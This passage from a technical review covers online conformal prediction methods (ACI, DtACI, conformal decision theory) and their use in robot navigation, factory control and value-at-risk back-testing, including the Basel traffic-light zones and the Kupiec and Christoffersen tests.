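Their experiments went better than this worst case. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% target and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. ACI's coverage varied no more than independent coin tosses with the right probability would, while a fixed risk level failed badly for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, in the 2008 crisis. But a month of poor coverage can go unnoticed in a 500-day average. ACI's coverage also varied much more when they scored forecasts by absolute instead of relative error.

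### Guarantees over shorter periods

A small step size makes ACI slow to react to a change, and a large one makes its prediction sets unstable. DtACI, introduced in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), therefore runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and favours those with the lowest recent pinball loss. It controls the coverage error over every interval of a chosen width, though how tightly depends on how fast the data change. An earlier method, AgACI, gives the whole history about equal weight and can react too slowly to an abrupt shift.

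Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, rule out useless predictors using regret, which is the total pinball loss minus the loss of the best fixed set radius in hindsight. The predictor that alternates between including every outcome and including none can lose a constant amount more per case than that radius, in which case its regret grows in proportion to time. Their algorithm continually starts new copies of a base learner, each with a limited lifetime, and its regret over any interval of k cases grows roughly like √k. Low regret does not ensure coverage, so they prove approximate coverage separately.

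Bastani and colleagues require the right coverage among the days that share a threshold, and within each group of cases specified in advance. This rules out their own example, because coverage is zero on the days with empty sets. The guarantee is also closer to what a VaR maximiser wants, since the coverage record of a threshold applies to certificates based on it. The permitted error shrinks only like one over the square root of the number of days that share the threshold, so rarely used thresholds get weak guarantees. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) adds that the method adapts slowly to abrupt changes.

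Very tight control of the long-run frequency can make individual sets worse. A perfect predictor's sets would each miss with probability exactly 0.1. Over 1,000 cases, its number of misses would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it would usually stay within ACI's limit of 19 either side of 100. Over a million cases, the standard deviation would be 300, but ACI's limit is still 19. To stay within that limit, ACI must keep making its sets too large or too small.

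Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show when this conflict is unavoidable. They require the share of misses over T cases to be within a constant times T^(−β) of α. A larger β means tighter control, and ACI with a fixed step size has β = 1. They then consider T independent cases from one distribution and define the total error as the sum of the distances between each set's miss probability and α. Split conformal prediction has a total error of order √T. For β up to 1/2, an algorithm can match this rate and still meet the long-run requirement on every possible sequence. For larger β, the total error must grow at least like T^β.

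Their algorithm uses split conformal sets and overrides them only when necessary to keep the number of misses within the limit. ACI with shrinking steps also stays within the limit, but its total error is of order T^((1+β)/2). At β = 1/2 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, this is 1,000, compared with 100 for their algorithm. A hospital that wants each day's certificate to be informative should therefore accept looser control of the long-run frequency.

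All these updates require the decision maker to find out whether the prediction set contained the true outcome, but a doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient she sent home. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this kind of partial feedback.

### Tuning the decision directly

The same feedback can work without prediction sets. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a family of decision rules that run from cautious to bold as a single number λ increases. After each decision, the decision maker observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

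λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(α − loss_t),

where α is now the permitted average loss.

The doctor could send a patient home whenever the forecast probability of illness is below λ, and order tests otherwise. As before, the loss is 1 for sending a sick patient home and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.05, each such error lowers λ by 0.0475, and every other case raises it by 0.0025.

The guarantee requires the rules to be "eventually safe". There must be a level λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever happens. The K steps allow for a robot that cannot stop at once. If λ also starts no lower than λ_safe − η, then after t ≥ K steps

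average loss ≤ α + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K] / t.

Summing the updates as before gives a total loss of αt + (λ₁ − λ_{t+1})/η, and λ can never fall more than Kη below the safe level, because the losses will have dropped by then.

For the doctor, K is 1 and λ_safe is 0, since she tests everyone at that level. If she starts at λ = 0.1, the limit after 1,000 patients is 0.05 + (2 + 1)/1,000, or 5.3%. Testing always yields a utility of at least 4, so at most 5.3% of these patients end up below 4. This is a long-run counterpart of a VaR of 4.

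Testing everyone would also meet this limit, and Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee nothing about utility. The bound also allows long runs of failures. After 10,000 healthy patients, λ would be about 25, and the doctor could then send home more than 500 sick patients in a row before the rule became cautious again. Capping λ at 1 would cut the longest run to 22 and keep the guarantee, because the cap can only make her more careful.

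### Robots, factories and trading

Lekeufack and colleagues first tested the method on a robot crossing a busy area in one video of real pedestrians. Here λ was the weight on avoiding people, so they reversed the sign of the update. They aimed for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Smallest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
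| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| ACI sets, fastest version | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | Yes |
| Direct tuning, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Direct tuning, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

Lekeufack and colleagues report that direct tuning increased speed by about 29% over ACI. ACI enlarged its prediction sets after any wrong prediction, even for a pedestrian far from the robot's path, which often left the robot with nowhere to go. Direct tuning reacted only to people who came close.

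However, the average distance was a poor measure of safety, because every planner met the 2-metre target, including the one that ignored people and collided. A loss of 1 for coming within a metre of someone would have been closer to a VaR objective. The results come from only one scene, so we can't tell from them how often the method would fail elsewhere.

The factory test was a simulation in which a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and may drop at most 5% of them. The robot dropped 20% of items at full speed, and this share was proportional to speed, so the right speed was a quarter of the maximum. Without knowing this, the controller did about as well as a benchmark that always ran at the right speed. Two standard learning algorithms, one maximising successful grasps and the other minimising failures, exceeded the limit.

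In the trading test, an agent bought or short-sold a simulated stock every hour for five years, without trading costs. Its losing trades could total at most 25% a year. The controller kept to this limit whether the forecasts were slightly useful or slightly worse than useless. With useful forecasts, trading on every one of them earned more than the controller did but broke the limit, while ACI stayed far below the limit and gave up much of the profit. Since winning trades did not count toward the total, the limit was not a VaR for the agent's yearly result.

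Later work also calibrates decisions. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) starts from an existing policy and changes it only where risk control requires. The method works for any finite set of actions and any table of losses. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) builds controllers from requirements in ordinary language and calibrates one caution parameter. Its guarantee limits the expected loss on the next case instead of a long-run average, but it requires exchangeable data and a loss that never rises with caution, so it does not cover arbitrary drift. Lekeufack and colleagues had described a similar version for a fixed batch of data, which requires knowing what the loss would have been at other levels of caution.

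### Back-testing value-at-risk forecasts

Banks have long experience of checking VaR forecasts on drifting data. The simplest check is to count exceedances, the days on which the loss is larger than the forecast limit. Under the Basel rules, which the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) publishes, the count over 250 days determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement:

| Zone | Exceedances of the 99% VaR | Multiplier |
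|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A year of data does not reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. The BIS calculates that an accurate model has exactly five exceedances in 6.7% of samples, and the same binomial formula gives about an 11% chance of five or more. A model whose limits fail at twice the intended rate still falls in the green zone 44% of the time.

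The Kupiec test does the same count for any period. For x exceedances in T days, it computes

2 × [x ln(x/(αT)) + (T − x) ln((T − x)/((1 − α)T))],

and rejects the forecasts at the 5% significance level if the result is above 3.84. For 32 exceedances of a 99% VaR in 1,751 days, when about 17.5 are due, the result is 9.7.

This count ignores the order of the days. Malecka's *Testing for a serial correlation* (2021) argues that detecting clusters of exceedances may matter more in practice. The Christoffersen test checks whether an exceedance is more likely the day after another one, and the dynamic quantile test checks whether any earlier information predicts exceedances. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists all three as standard tools.

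*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the VaR forecasts of large US banks were too cautious before and after the 2008 crisis, but that exceedances during the crisis were excessive and clustered. A long-run average of exceedances could have hidden this failure. An earlier version, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), reports that forecasts from GARCH models, which update volatility after each day's return, had fewer exceedances in the crisis and no clusters.

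Passing the tests is still weak evidence. In *Reliable Value at Risk Estimations with Conformal Prediction*, Ivancevic, Nguyen and Luo simulated four kinds of market and found that a VaR estimated once and never updated passed both the Kupiec and Christoffersen tests in three of them. They also used AgACI and DtACI to put a band below each VaR forecast for a portfolio of 24 bonds. The DtACI bands were narrower on average, but widened much more during the COVID-19 crisis and the shocks of 2022.

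### How conformal forecasts performed

A VaR forecast is a one-sided prediction set for the loss, so these tests also apply to conformal methods. Retzlaff, Schlembach and colleagues (2025) formalized this equivalence in *Testing Marginal and Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction for Non-Stationary Time Series*. They applied such tests to simulated, electricity and financial data and found clusters of misses and failures to adapt that did not show up in average coverage.

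*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) compares conformal corrections to VaR forecasts for the US stock market from 2018 to 2024. Besides ACI and DtACI, it tests two methods that weight past forecast errors. One gives more weight to recent days, and the other also favours days when volatility was similar to today's. Neither has ACI's long-run guarantee, and their coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of forecast errors on the weighted days differs from today's.

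The table shows results for a 99% VaR whose underlying forecast comes from historical simulation, which takes a quantile of the last 500 days. The exceedance rate should be 1% in every column.

| Correction | All days | Calmest fifth of days | Most volatile fifth | Average loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 1.71% | 1.71% | 3.14% | 4.30% |
| ACI | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
| DtACI | 1.88% | 3.13% | 2.00% | 3.25% |
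| Recent days | 0.86% | 0.85% | 1.14% | 4.93% |
| Recent and similar days | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% | 5.21% |

Schmitt attributes ACI's excess exceedances in volatile periods to its design, since it raises the limit only after an exceedance. But much of the weighted methods' advantage comes from setting higher limits in general. In the most volatile fifth, ACI's rate was 1.5 times its overall rate, compared with 1.3 and 1.4 times for the weighted methods. The counts are also small, with about eight exceedances for ACI and four for the method that favours recent days. Across sixteen other portfolios, the ranking in volatile periods was the same (1.64%, 1.21% and 0.82%), and the methods with fewer exceedances again set higher limits.

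ACI's theorem explains little of its performance here. With a step size of 0.005, it guarantees only that the exceedance rate over 1,751 days is within 11 percentage points of the 1% target. A step size of 0.05 would reduce that margin to 1.2 points, but a single exceedance at the 1% level would then force the bank to report an infinite VaR for the next 79 trading days.

The underlying forecast made a larger difference to clustering. With historical simulation, at most 1 of the 16 portfolios passed the dynamic quantile test at the 99% level, whichever correction Schmitt used. With a GARCH model, 4 passed without correction, and 13 or 14 passed with ACI, the fixed window or either weighted method.
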